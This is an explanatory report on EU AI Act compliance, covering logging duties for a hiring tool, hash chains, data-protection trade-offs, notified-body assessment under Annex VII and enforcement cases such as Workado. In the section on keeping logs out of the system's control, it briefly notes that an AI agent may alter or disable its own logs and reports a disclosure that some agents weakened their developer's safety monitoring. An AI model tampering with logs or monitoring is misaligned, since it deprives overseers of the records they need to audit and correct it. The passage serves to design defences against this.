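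Who controls the logs depends on how the provider delivers the product. The provider will normally hold them if the hiring tool runs on its servers, and the employer will if it installs the tool on its own computers. The company that supplies the language model may also hold its own logs, which neither the provider nor the employer can open. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between provider and supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include access to these logs.

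Under Article 21, a competent authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain access to the logs a provider controls. The authority must keep what it receives confidential. For logs that only the employer holds, the Act places a more general duty on deployers to cooperate with authorities.

The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the sale but its logs for as little as six months, so an inspector who arrives after two years may find a complete test report and no logs from the period in question. Six months is only a minimum, though. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until a former colleague with a similar CV gets the job, and a provider that knows this will find it hard to argue that keeping logs for six months is "appropriate".

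### How the two draft standards divide the work

Two standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. Its November 2025 draft, which CEN put out for comment in Europe, covers what triggers a log entry, what the entry contains, and how to store the logs and control access to them. CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, deals with logging under the AI Act, with separate clauses on events that point to a risk or a substantial modification, events for monitoring by providers and deployers, and the minimum logging for biometric systems.

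Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one adds the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. A provider will need both, because prEN 18229-1 incorporates requirements from ISO/IEC 24970 and from the standards on risk and quality management.

Neither standard appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, so publication may be close. prEN 18229-1 entered the enquiry stage on 28 May, and European Parliament Research still listed it as unfinished on 21 October. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

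For Article 12, the European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider can test its logs against this definition by giving a month of them to an engineer from another team and asking which version was running on the 14th and whether anyone used the tool to rank nurses.

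### How risk decides which events to log

A log of every calculation a system makes would be impractical to search. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 therefore requires the organisation to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log.

For the hiring tool, the provider could start with the career gap hazard. Version 3.3 may fail to convert employment dates if it cannot read them, so each failure is worth logging. The provider's claim holds only for a cut-off of 70 points, so every change to the cut-off needs an entry with the old and new values and the person who made it. The provider can leave out routine events unrelated to any hazard, such as a recruiter resizing a window.

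CEN's European draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, such as when a recruiter never opens the applications that the tool set aside for a person to read. Many programs log only what they do, so the provider has to add a timer that makes a log entry when a deadline is missed.

Under the European draft, if the harm from any identified hazard is irreversible, the provider must keep log entries at least until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job opportunity would often count as irreversible, which is another reason to keep a hiring tool's logs for longer than six months.

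All these choices go into the technical documentation. The international draft requires the provider to explain and justify its criteria for relevant events, the accuracy of its timestamps and any limits it set for privacy or storage reasons. The provider must also specify what happens when logging fails, for example when the memory is full. An assessor can therefore examine the choice of events before the first sale, when no logs from real use exist yet.

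The provider can also test the logging function at that stage. It could submit 200 applications, including 10 unreadable files, change the cut-off five times and restart the server halfway through. The test would pass if the log contained an entry for each of the 205 events (200 outcomes and 5 changes).

The initial selection of what to log will probably miss something. The international draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the selection.

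### A complete log entry

The international draft lists five typical components of an entry: a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity indicator. Reconstructing a decision takes more information. Someone with the entry, the CV and an archived copy of the software should be able to run the application again and get the same score. The values below are illustrative, and the fingerprints and hashes, explained in the next part, are shortened.

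| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Reveals gaps in the sequence |
| Time | 2028-01-18T09:42:17.312+01:00 | Places the event in order, with its time zone |
| Source | Ranking service, server 2 | Identifies the component that made the entry |
| Event | Application scored | Lets a reader filter by type |
| Severity | Information | Separates routine events from errors |
| System version | 3.3, program fingerprint 7c1e… | Connects the decision to a test report |
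| Language model | Release of 4 March 2027, randomness setting 0 | Makes a second run comparable |
| Vacancy | V-2071, job description version 4 | Identifies what the tool compared the CV with |
| Application | A-90417, CV fingerprint b83d… | Identifies the input without copying it |
| Extracted values | 72 months of experience; 2 of 3 required skills | Shows what the tool read in the CV |
| Cut-off | 70 points | Explains the outcome |
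| Output | 68 points, not shortlisted | Records the outcome |
| Errors | None | Excludes a known failure |
| Related entry | 48,209, text extracted from CV | Leads to the previous stage |
| Previous hash | 5e90… | Connects the entry to the one before |
| Hash | d21f… | Reveals later changes |

Suppose the applicant complains that she has eleven years of experience. The entry contains 72 months, or six years, so the program probably missed a five-year job. The related entry from the earlier text-extraction stage should show whether that stage dropped the job. A log with only the score would have shown only that she was two points short.

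The recruiter's later decision gets its own entry with the same application number. This entry should include the recruiter's user number and the times she opened the application and made her decision. If she confirmed the rejection four seconds after opening a three-page CV, she can hardly have read it, though a longer gap would not prove that she had.

When something goes wrong, the entry needs extra fields. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technology association's summary of the international draft, lists the error code, the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback and whether the system notified the user. For the hiring tool, these fields would distinguish an applicant with no experience from one whose CV the program could not open.

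### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A company that faces a discrimination complaint may be tempted to change its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short value that a fixed formula calculates from data, so anyone with the same data gets the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash.

In a toy example, each entry contains only an applicant's number and score, so 41768 means that applicant 417 scored 68 points. Putting the previous hash in front of the entry gives a number, and the new hash is the remainder after dividing that number by 997. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 000.

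| Entry | Content | Number to divide by 997 | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41768 | 00041768 | 891 |
| 2 | 41874 | 89141874 | 104 |
| 3 | 41971 | 10441971 | 390 |

To check the log, an inspector recalculates each hash from the contents and compares it with the stored one. Suppose someone lowers the second applicant's score from 74 to 69, below the cut-off, to make a rejection look correct. The second entry then gives a hash of 99, but the stored hash is 104. The forger can replace 104 with 99, but then the third entry gives 884 instead of 390. Deleting the second entry also fails, because the third entry would then follow directly on 891 and give 201 instead of 390. Inserting an entry or changing the order also breaks the chain.

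Real systems use a much stronger formula, such as SHA-256, whose result is usually written as 64 characters. A forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same remainder under the toy formula, but there is no known practical way to find one that gives the same SHA-256 result.

Even a hash chain with a strong formula does not detect two kinds of alteration. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still have the correct hashes, 891 and 104, and the log looks like one that ended earlier. The owner of the log can also change the second score to 69 and recalculate the hashes from that entry onward. The hashes are then 891, 99 and 884, all correct for the new contents.

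The provider can close both gaps by regularly sending the number of entries and the latest hash to an outside party, such as a commercial timestamping service. In this example, the outside party would hold "3 entries, 390". An inspector who compares that record with the log will detect either change, because the shortened log has two entries and ends in 104, and the rewritten log ends in 884. The outside party never sees an applicant's data.

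The protection covers only the entries made before the hash was lodged. A provider that lodges a hash every hour can still rewrite the last hour of entries, and one that does so once a month can rewrite almost a month. Lodging the hash with the employer might be enough if the provider is the only suspect, but the employer is a poor choice when an applicant complains about both companies.

The AI Act does not mention hash chains. Under the international draft, the organisation must identify its requirements for protecting the integrity of logs, and the draft lists checks for tampering as a possible part of logging. A provider could use storage that prevents overwriting instead of a hash chain, but an inspector would then have to trust whoever runs the storage.

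### What an intact log cannot show

An unbroken chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the provider lodged the hash. It does not prove that the log is complete, because the chain covers only events that the system recorded. If the logging service is down for an hour, the next entry still takes the next number in the sequence. An inspector can look for such gaps by comparing the log with an independent count. If the employer's application portal received 1,204 applications and the log contains outcomes for 1,187, 17 applications are unaccounted for.

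An entry may also have been false from the start. An engineer might install version 3.4 and forget to update the label, so that every entry is labelled 3.3. The hash chain would preserve the mistake. The sample entry reduces this risk by including a fingerprint of the program, which the logging service calculates from the installed files. Names can also be wrong, because two recruiters who share a login will appear as one person. Rerunning a sample of old applications can uncover some false entries, if the archived version always gives the same application the same score.

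Logs are weakest as evidence of whether a decision was right. The sample entry shows that the tool gave the applicant 68 points against a cut-off of 70, but not whether she could do the job. Even 100,000 accurate entries would not give the miss rate, because that depends on how many rejected applicants were qualified, and the tool has no data on this. *Can AI be Auditable?*, by Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), distinguishes auditability, the capacity of a system to be independently assessed, from explainability. Access to logs is part of auditability. An auditor can use them to establish exactly what a model did without understanding why.

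Logs make it easier to find out whether decisions were right. An inspector can use the log to draw a random sample of rejected job applications for recruiters to review. Without a log, the provider would have to supply the sample and could pick the easy cases. Providers can also use logs to detect declining performance.

### Keeping the log out of the system's control

ISO/IEC 24970 allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system. Outside is safer, because a fault that crashes the hiring tool may also crash a logger running inside it, and the entries about the crash would be lost. An attacker who takes over the tool could also erase traces of the attack from an internal log.

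An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using other software, may be able to change its own log or switch off logging if it has permission to change files on a server. It might do this only to free up disk space. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

The usual solution is to put a separate service between the AI system and everything it communicates with. The service records each request before it reaches the system and each response before it goes out. It stores the entries under an account that the system cannot use and that different staff administer. If the system must write its own entries, it gets permission to add them but not to change or delete any. The service can also raise an alarm when entries stop arriving, since this may mean that someone has disabled the log.

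This arrangement records only what passes through the service. If the hiring tool can also reach the internet by another route, that traffic will not appear in the logs. The provider therefore has to block other routes or log them as well.

The same caution applies to what a language model writes about itself. A model might add a note that it ranked an applicant low because she lacked spreadsheet skills. The log is objective evidence that the model wrote this note. That the missing skills lowered her score is a separate claim, which the provider could test by adding the skills to the CV and scoring it again.

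### Data protection and storage

A detailed log of a hiring tool contains personal data about rejected applicants. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and not to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. But someone investigating discrimination would want every CV kept for years, along with the applicant's age and the reasons for any career gap.

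Articles 19 and 26(6) do not fully resolve this conflict, because their six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR does not set a number of months for logs. The more natural reading is that the minimum still applies unless a specific rule sets another period, and that the GDPR limits what goes into the log and how long the provider keeps it beyond the minimum. A provider that deleted everything after four weeks and cited the general principle would take a considerable risk. The argument that the AI Act justifies recording everything is also weak, because Article 12 requires logging only of events relevant to its purposes.

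Providers can largely solve this problem by splitting up the data and giving each part its own deadline. The table shows a possible arrangement for the hiring tool.

| Data | Held by | Kept for | What becomes impossible after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | Employer | Until the deadline for complaints has passed | Running the application again |
| List matching application numbers to names | Employer | As long as the CV | Finding the decision about a named person |
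| Log entries without names | Provider | 12 months | Tracing a single decision |
| Monthly counts by version, with and without a career gap | Provider | Ten years, with the technical documentation | – |

The GDPR still covers entries with the names removed if someone can connect them to a person, so the provider still has to protect them. The monthly counts are safer to keep for years, but an inspector can't verify them once the entries are deleted. Having an outsider check a sample before deletion would help. Career gaps are sensitive because they may reflect illness or childbirth. To compare shortlisting rates, the log only needs to record whether a gap exceeded a year, not the reason for it.

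Deletion can also conflict with the hash chain. If an entry contains the text of a CV and the employer has to erase it, the hash no longer matches. To avoid this, the entry includes only a fingerprint of the CV, calculated from the CV and a long random number that the employer stores with it. When the employer deletes the CV and the random number, the fingerprint stays in the log and the hashes still match. If the fingerprint were calculated from the CV alone, anyone with a copy of the CV could recalculate it and find the applicant in the log. To delete the oldest entries, the provider keeps the last deleted entry's hash as the chain's new starting point.

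Access to logs also creates risks. According to VDE, the international draft allows third parties to access logs only if they have the necessary permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

Storage costs depend mainly on the type of input. A hiring tool that logs 2 kilobytes per application produces about 200 megabytes a year from 100,000 applications. A camera that records continuously at 4 megabits per second produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, or almost 8 terabytes in six months, and a hundred such cameras produce nearly 800 terabytes. Cost therefore hardly justifies leaving details out of a hiring tool's log, but it is a serious constraint for face recognition and vehicles.

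Providers of systems with cameras can reduce the volume of their logs by keeping full images only for selected events. The minimum logging requirement for remote biometric identification, for example, covers input data only where a search led to a match. The international draft also allows the frequency of logging to vary, for example by increasing during a cyberattack. Both methods save storage and protect passers-by, but they remove the images an investigator would need to find a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise. A police force could keep a small random sample of unmatched images for a short time and have staff compare them with the watchlist, but it would then be storing the faces of people it had no reason to suspect.

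## How an assessor examines the file and treats unsupported claims

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a notified body assesses a system before sale. Suppose a provider develops face identification software that casinos will use at the door to recognise people who have barred themselves from gambling. The provider must follow this procedure because there is no full set of harmonised standards for it to apply. If the software were for police forces, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

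### The steps of Annex VII

The procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page has two parts. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system. On a separate application, it also examines the technical documentation of the AI system the provider wants to sell, and the provider can fail this examination even if its quality management system has passed.

The body always examines the documentation, but each further step has its own condition. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data only where relevant and only as far as its task requires. If the casino software's provider claims that no face in the test was also in the training data, the body has a good reason to ask for both sets, because it needs them to check for overlap. The body may access the data remotely, so the provider does not have to hand over copies of millions of faces.

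If the file is not enough for a proper assessment, the body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. This is the usual remedy when a figure is missing.

Under Annex VII, the body "may" demand more evidence, but if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall" run its own, "as appropriate". On a natural reading, a body that distrusts a test cannot simply note its doubts and issue the certificate, though it has some freedom to decide what to test.

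Even a small test by the body can be useful. Suppose the provider reports 2 false matches in 6,300 searches, which is just enough evidence to support its claimed limit of 0.1%. The body then runs 1,000 searches with its own volunteers. Finding no false matches would add little, since 1,000 searches without one support only a limit of 0.3%. Finding five would be strong evidence against the claim, because a system within the limit would produce five or more in fewer than one in 250 such tests.

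The body may examine the trained model and its parameters (the numbers set during training) only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and the law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. The body can measure an error rate just by running the product, but it might need the parameters if it suspected that somebody had trained the model to ignore one particular face, because an ordinary test would almost certainly miss this.

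The body then gives the provider its decision and the reasons for it. If the system meets the Section 2 requirements, the body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate identifies the system and states any conditions for the certificate's validity. For the casino software, a condition could limit the watchlist to 2,000 photographs. If the system does not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail.

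Training data that doesn't meet the requirements is the most expensive problem for the provider, which must retrain the system before applying again. The assessor must explain in the refusal what was wrong with the data. A missing report may take a few days to find, but retraining produces a new model that the provider must test again.

### Four claims in one file

The table applies these steps to four claims about the casino software. The figures are illustrative.

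| Claim and support | Assessor's question | Likely finding | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 0.1% false matches on lists of up to 2,000 photographs": full report, 2 errors in 6,300 independent searches, with logs | Do the test conditions resemble a casino entrance? | Shown, for lists of up to 2,000 | Nothing further; the certificate can state the limit |
| "Recognises at least 90% of barred guests in dim light": a one-page summary giving a rate of 94% | How many people did the provider test, and with which version? | Not shown, though the test may be sound | The full report with individual results, or a new test |
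| "Works equally well for all age groups": a letter from the supplier of the matching model | What did the supplier measure, and does it hold for this product? | Not shown for the finished product | The supplier's results plus a check on casino cameras, or the provider's own test by age group |
| "Staff reject false matches before anyone is turned away": no data | What share of false matches do they reject? | Not shown, and serious | A test with casino staff on 200 alerts, half of them false |

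None of the three adverse findings means that the claim is false, because a nonconformity can mean either that a requirement is not met or that nobody has shown that it is. Article 11 requires the provider to demonstrate compliance, and the assessor cannot certify compliance based on an unsupported claim. The provider may find this unfair if the claim later turns out to be true.

The summary in the second row could come from a good test or a poor one. If the provider tested 50 people, a rate of 94% means the software recognised 47, and the true rate could be as low as 85%. With 500 people, the lower bound would be about 92% and the test would support the claim. The assessor should therefore ask for the report before ordering a new test.

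The supplier's letter is objective evidence that the supplier made a statement. If the supplier tested its model on passport photographs, the letter is little evidence of how the model will perform with a camera above a casino door. The European Union has made breaches of the duty to have a written agreement with suppliers, described earlier, punishable by a fine. The duty does not cover free and open-source components, except general-purpose models, so a provider that downloads an open-source face model may get no help from its developers and will have to run the test itself.

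A provider can sometimes fix an unsupported claim by deleting it. For example, it can delete "the fastest system in Europe" because no legal requirement depends on it. Deleting the claim about staff would not be enough, because Article 14 requires the provider to design remote biometric identification so that two people separately confirm an identification before the customer acts on it. The file would still contain no evidence that this safeguard works.

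The staff test should cover pairs of guards, because the same lookalikes will probably fool both. If each guard accepts 10% of false matches, both would accept only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but the real figure could be much closer to 10%.

Smaller firms can make the same claims on the simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The bodies don't have to accept the claims themselves without further evidence, because the 2026 amendment left their power to demand it unchanged. If the form has room only for the 94% figure, the assessor can still ask for the 500 individual results.

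### Sampling

An assessor rarely has time to trace every statement in a file back to its source. Suppose a file contains 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and the assessor checks 20 at random. The chance of checking at least one unsupported claim is about 66%, but the chance of checking any particular claim is only 10%.

A sensible assessor starts with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, then checks a random sample of the rest. The sample should be random because a provider that can predict the selection can tidy up those pages and neglect the others. For the same reason, the assessor should choose the sample rather than accept examples from the provider.

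The same method works for the records behind a test. If 5% of the records are wrong, an assessor who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The assessor then needs to know what caused it, because a mislabelled photograph may be an isolated slip, whereas a script that discards failed searches would distort every figure in the report.

Notified bodies may also use sampling to choose which files to examine. Under Annex VII, the provider has to submit the technical documentation for each AI system. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, notified bodies examine only a representative selection of files for many devices in the middle risk classes. A manufacturer with thirty similar products may therefore sell some of them before anyone outside the company has read their files. The amended Article 43 applies Annex VII's rules on data access, further tests and model access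 to AI in medical devices but does not mention sampling, so it is unclear whether notified bodies can continue to skip files for devices that contain high-risk AI.

### Grading nonconformities

The AI Act does not grade nonconformities, but auditors of management systems usually grade them under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for certification bodies. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can amount to a major one.

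One unsigned test report in a set of forty would normally be a minor nonconformity. If all forty were unsigned and nobody at the company could explain who approves a release, it would be a major one. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the auditor has to verify that the company has corrected a major nonconformity before the company gets its certificate, but only has to accept the company's plan for correcting a minor one.

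A joint audit programme for medical devices, run by Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, grades each finding from 1 to 5. A finding starts at 1 if the requirement affects the device indirectly and at 3 if it affects the device directly. The auditor adds a point if the same problem turned up in an earlier audit, another if the company has no documented procedure, and another if faulty devices reached the market, up to a maximum of 5. If a manufacturer with no written release procedure sold a version that had failed its test, the finding would get a 5 (3 + 1 + 1). The scale helps different auditors reach the same grade, but it does not measure how badly a patient could be hurt.

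These grades were made for management systems and fit product assessment less well. Annex VII provides for a certificate if the AI system is in conformity and a refusal if it is not, with no option to issue a certificate on a promise to supply missing evidence later. Conditions on a certificate can restrict how customers use the system, but they would be a poor substitute for a test. On this reading, the missing data on casino staff would block the certificate even if the provider promised to run the test the following spring.

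### How medical device assessors examine AI

Notified bodies for medical devices assessed AI for years before the AI Act. Two of their associations, the European group Team-NB and the German group IG-NB, published a joint questionnaire on AI in medical devices in 2024. It covers the competence of the manufacturer's staff, the product's intended purpose, data management, model development and monitoring after sale. To answer many of the questions, a manufacturer needs records, such as one showing how it kept test data separate from training data.

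The associations consider a device that keeps learning after sale certifiable only if the manufacturer takes measures to keep it within the validated range. For example, if a program that detects fractures retrains itself every night on a hospital's latest X-rays, then by the next morning the test report in the file describes a model that is no longer in use. The manufacturer could meet this objection by automatically checking each new model against a fixed test set and blocking any that falls below the limit.

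The questionnaire has no legal force. A manufacturer could answer some of its questions by describing a procedure, so the questionnaire's value as a check depends on whether the assessor asks for the result. But it is the closest thing notified bodies have to common practice for AI, and assessors of biometric systems could use most of it.

The European Union is reforming its medical device law, and the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The TÜV-Verband has also criticised the European Parliament's health committee over plans for fewer independent checks. The association has an interest in the outcome because it represents German testing companies, which would lose work. Its concern about patients is still reasonable, because a manufacturer that assesses its own device has less reason to look for failures.

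### When no outsider reads the file before sale

Under internal control, the provider of the hiring tool does not have to take any of these steps. The first outsider to read the file may be a market surveillance authority that writes to the provider two years later because a rejected applicant has complained. If nobody complains, the file may never have an outside reader, since the Act does not require authorities to check a minimum share of files.

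Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It can obtain the source code by reasoned request, but only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. For the hiring tool, the code would show how the program converts employment dates into months of experience, but not why the language model rates one CV higher than another, because that depends on the model's parameters. Article 74 mentions only source code, and it is uncertain whether this includes the trained model.

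The authority also has the general powers of EU market surveillance law. It can inspect premises without notice and acquire products under a cover identity. An inspector could therefore pose as an employer, subscribe to the hiring tool and upload 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. This may be more informative than a long correspondence about the file. An equality body that finds the documentation insufficient can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

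A provider that never measured its error rate can run a test after it receives a request for evidence. The test may show that the current version is accurate, but not that the provider had demonstrated this before the sale, as the Act requires. If the provider still has the earlier version and its data, it can still find out whether the tool its customers used worked.

Article 99 provides for fines if a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a notified body or authority. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower, and the European Union extended this rule to small mid-caps in 2026. A firm in either group with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €1 million, while a large company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk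 up to €20 million.

This provision would cover a provider that failed three tests, passed the fourth and sent only the fourth report when an authority asked for all of them. Whether it would cover the sentence "performs reliably" in the original file is less clear, because the sentence is vague, not plainly false, and the provider did not write it in reply to a request. The better objection is that the file fails to demonstrate compliance. A provider that fails to meet its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same relief for smaller firms. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is therefore lower than the maximum for the failure the provider is trying to hide. If an authority imposed only the smaller fine, a provider could decide that misleading it was worth the risk.

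The AI Office has these powers for the systems it supervises, which would include a hiring tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can also order the company to explain the system and preserve data. Under EU rules, the Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer fully or risk a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

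### Whether product procedures suit AI

Critics disagree more about the systems that follow another procedure than about Annex VII. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examined the procedures in the product laws the Act refers to. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of testing and certification companies, but write in their own name.

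They argue that an assessor of AI has to examine the organisation behind the product and keep it under surveillance. A single inspection cannot show how a continuously learning system will behave next year, and it may not show how an opaque one behaves now. Annex VII includes both an audit of the quality system and later surveillance, but many product procedures include neither. For many recreational boats, for example, the builder can have a notified body examine the design and then check for itself that the finished boats match that design. If such a boat has an AI collision warning system, nobody outside the company would examine how the builder handles software updates.

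The original version of the Act let manufacturers follow these procedures with only some of Annex VII's checks added. The Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added the audit of the quality system but removed the checks on the documentation and the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some manufacturers could then pass without any assessment of the AI system itself.

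The final text addresses much of this criticism. It adds the audit and surveillance of the quality system, and keeps the rules on data access, further tests, model access and retraining. The boat builder's notified body would therefore have to examine both the company and the collision warning system. But manufacturers that are allowed to avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards can still do so, on the conditions described earlier, and those that do would have no outside auditor.

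The amendment did not solve another problem that Jacobs and colleagues identified. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, but the Medical Devices Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, including some in its highest risk class. Their example is custom-made software that supports diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Since a notified body does not have to assess the device, the AI in it is not high-risk, and the Section 2 requirements do not apply.

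One reply is that the product laws have already sorted products by danger, and a second classification would add cost without making anyone safer. This is reasonable for products whose main dangers have nothing to do with AI, but it does not explain the exemption for custom-made software, because device law itself recognises the high risk. Jacobs and colleagues argue persuasively that the legislators probably did not intend this gap.

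Critics of internal control also point out that it has no equivalent of the surveillance in Annex VII. The provider of a hiring tool must monitor the tool after sale, but no outside body audits whether the provider does so. A defender of internal control could reply that market surveillance authorities fill this role, and that compulsory audits would be too expensive for thousands of low-priced programs. Whether the authorities can fill the role depends on how many inspectors they have.

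### Who pays the assessor

The casino software's provider chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

The PIP breast implant case shows how little an assessor may learn from announced visits and documents that the company has prepared. PIP, a French company, sold implants filled with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do these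 things unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. PIP also deceived the auditors, so the case does not show that the fee influenced TÜV Rheinland.

Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and bars them from consultancy that could compromise that independence. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and notified bodies must inform one another about certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. A notified body's duty to run its own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory also goes further than the duties in the PIP case. However, Annex VII calls for "periodic audits" and does not mention unannounced ones.

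For systems under the AI Office, the European Union has made the assessor partly independent of the provider. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it inadequately. This seems better than changing who pays, because a body that doesn't depend on the provider for its next assignment has less reason to please that provider. No high-risk duties apply yet, so it is unknown whether this arrangement makes AI assessments stricter.

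### How many assessors there are

The number of notified bodies under the AI Act is unclear as of early December 2026. The European Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 35* page. Company announcements are not a reliable substitute because companies can confuse accreditation with designation.

DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first accredited body for AI biometric systems. It said it was "now authorized" to assess three types of these systems. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same types. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent. According to the *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, only bodies that an authority has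 verified, designated and notified to the Commission and the other member states may perform assessments under the Act. Neither company announced that it had completed these steps, so DEKRA's announcement did not support its claim to be authorized.

A country cannot designate any assessor until it has a notifying authority, the body responsible for notified bodies. Member states have been late in setting up their national authorities, which delays designation and was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from faster designation, but the European Union also acknowledged that the national frameworks for conformity assessment were late.

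Existing notified bodies could use their interim powers to relieve such a shortage. To use these powers, a body must have shown in its earlier notification that it is independent of providers, does no conflicting work for them, and has the necessary competence and staff. The European Union does not require a new examination in AI before the body starts work, so a body that passed these checks in 2020 for its knowledge of heart valves could start while knowing little about machine learning.

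A recital in the amending regulation gives existing bodies these powers for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. If the powers ended then, they would expire six months before the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply on 2 August 2028. However, Article 43 itself contains no end date and only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A body that applies in time can therefore probably continue while the authority considers its application, but a manufacturer that needs a certificate in the summer of 2028 has good reason to ask its notified body about this now.

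## What checks of real claims have found

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how often notified bodies will find a claim unsupported. Consumer protection agencies, hospital researchers and public auditors have checked other claims about AI products against the evidence, though most of these checks were not conformity assessments. All three groups found companies that had claimed a property for their product when the evidence was missing or concerned something else.

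### A text detector with 98.3% accuracy

The Arizona company Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Until June 2024, Workado advertised the program on its website as 98% or 98.3% accurate and said it had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Its main customers included marketing writers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, traced the 98.3% figure to a test by students in Norway. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the students had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and made it freely available. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and got the 98.3% when they tested it on academic text. Workado used that figure without running a test of its own. The students had also published results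 for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

Workado used the students' test result for research abstracts to sell a product for marketing copy. It also advertised the product for use on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's output. The complaint includes no objection to the students' test, which kept the training data out of the test sets.

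The FTC was also slightly careless with the numbers. The model caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, but the FTC's press release gives 53% as its accuracy on general text and quotes an official who compared the product to a coin toss. If this figure and the 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), whereas a coin toss would clear only half. The product was still far worse than advertised, but the press release does not say how often it flags human work, which a student accused of cheating would most want to know.

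Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of August 2025 contains no fine, though a later violation can cost up to $53,088. The order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence before it makes or repeats any claim about how well a product detects AI content. This evidence must come from tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

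The company must also keep the test data, the reasons for its metrics, the steps it took to avoid overlap with the training data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use. It must keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints.

Customers will not necessarily see the evidence behind a claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post an online statement about the evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one. Two advocacy groups asked the agency to also require independent testing, but it replied that the order was already adequate.

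### Face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security products. Between 2018 and 2024, IntelliVision claimed that the software had zero gender or racial bias, that it was trained on millions of faces and that no photo or video could fool it. The company also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

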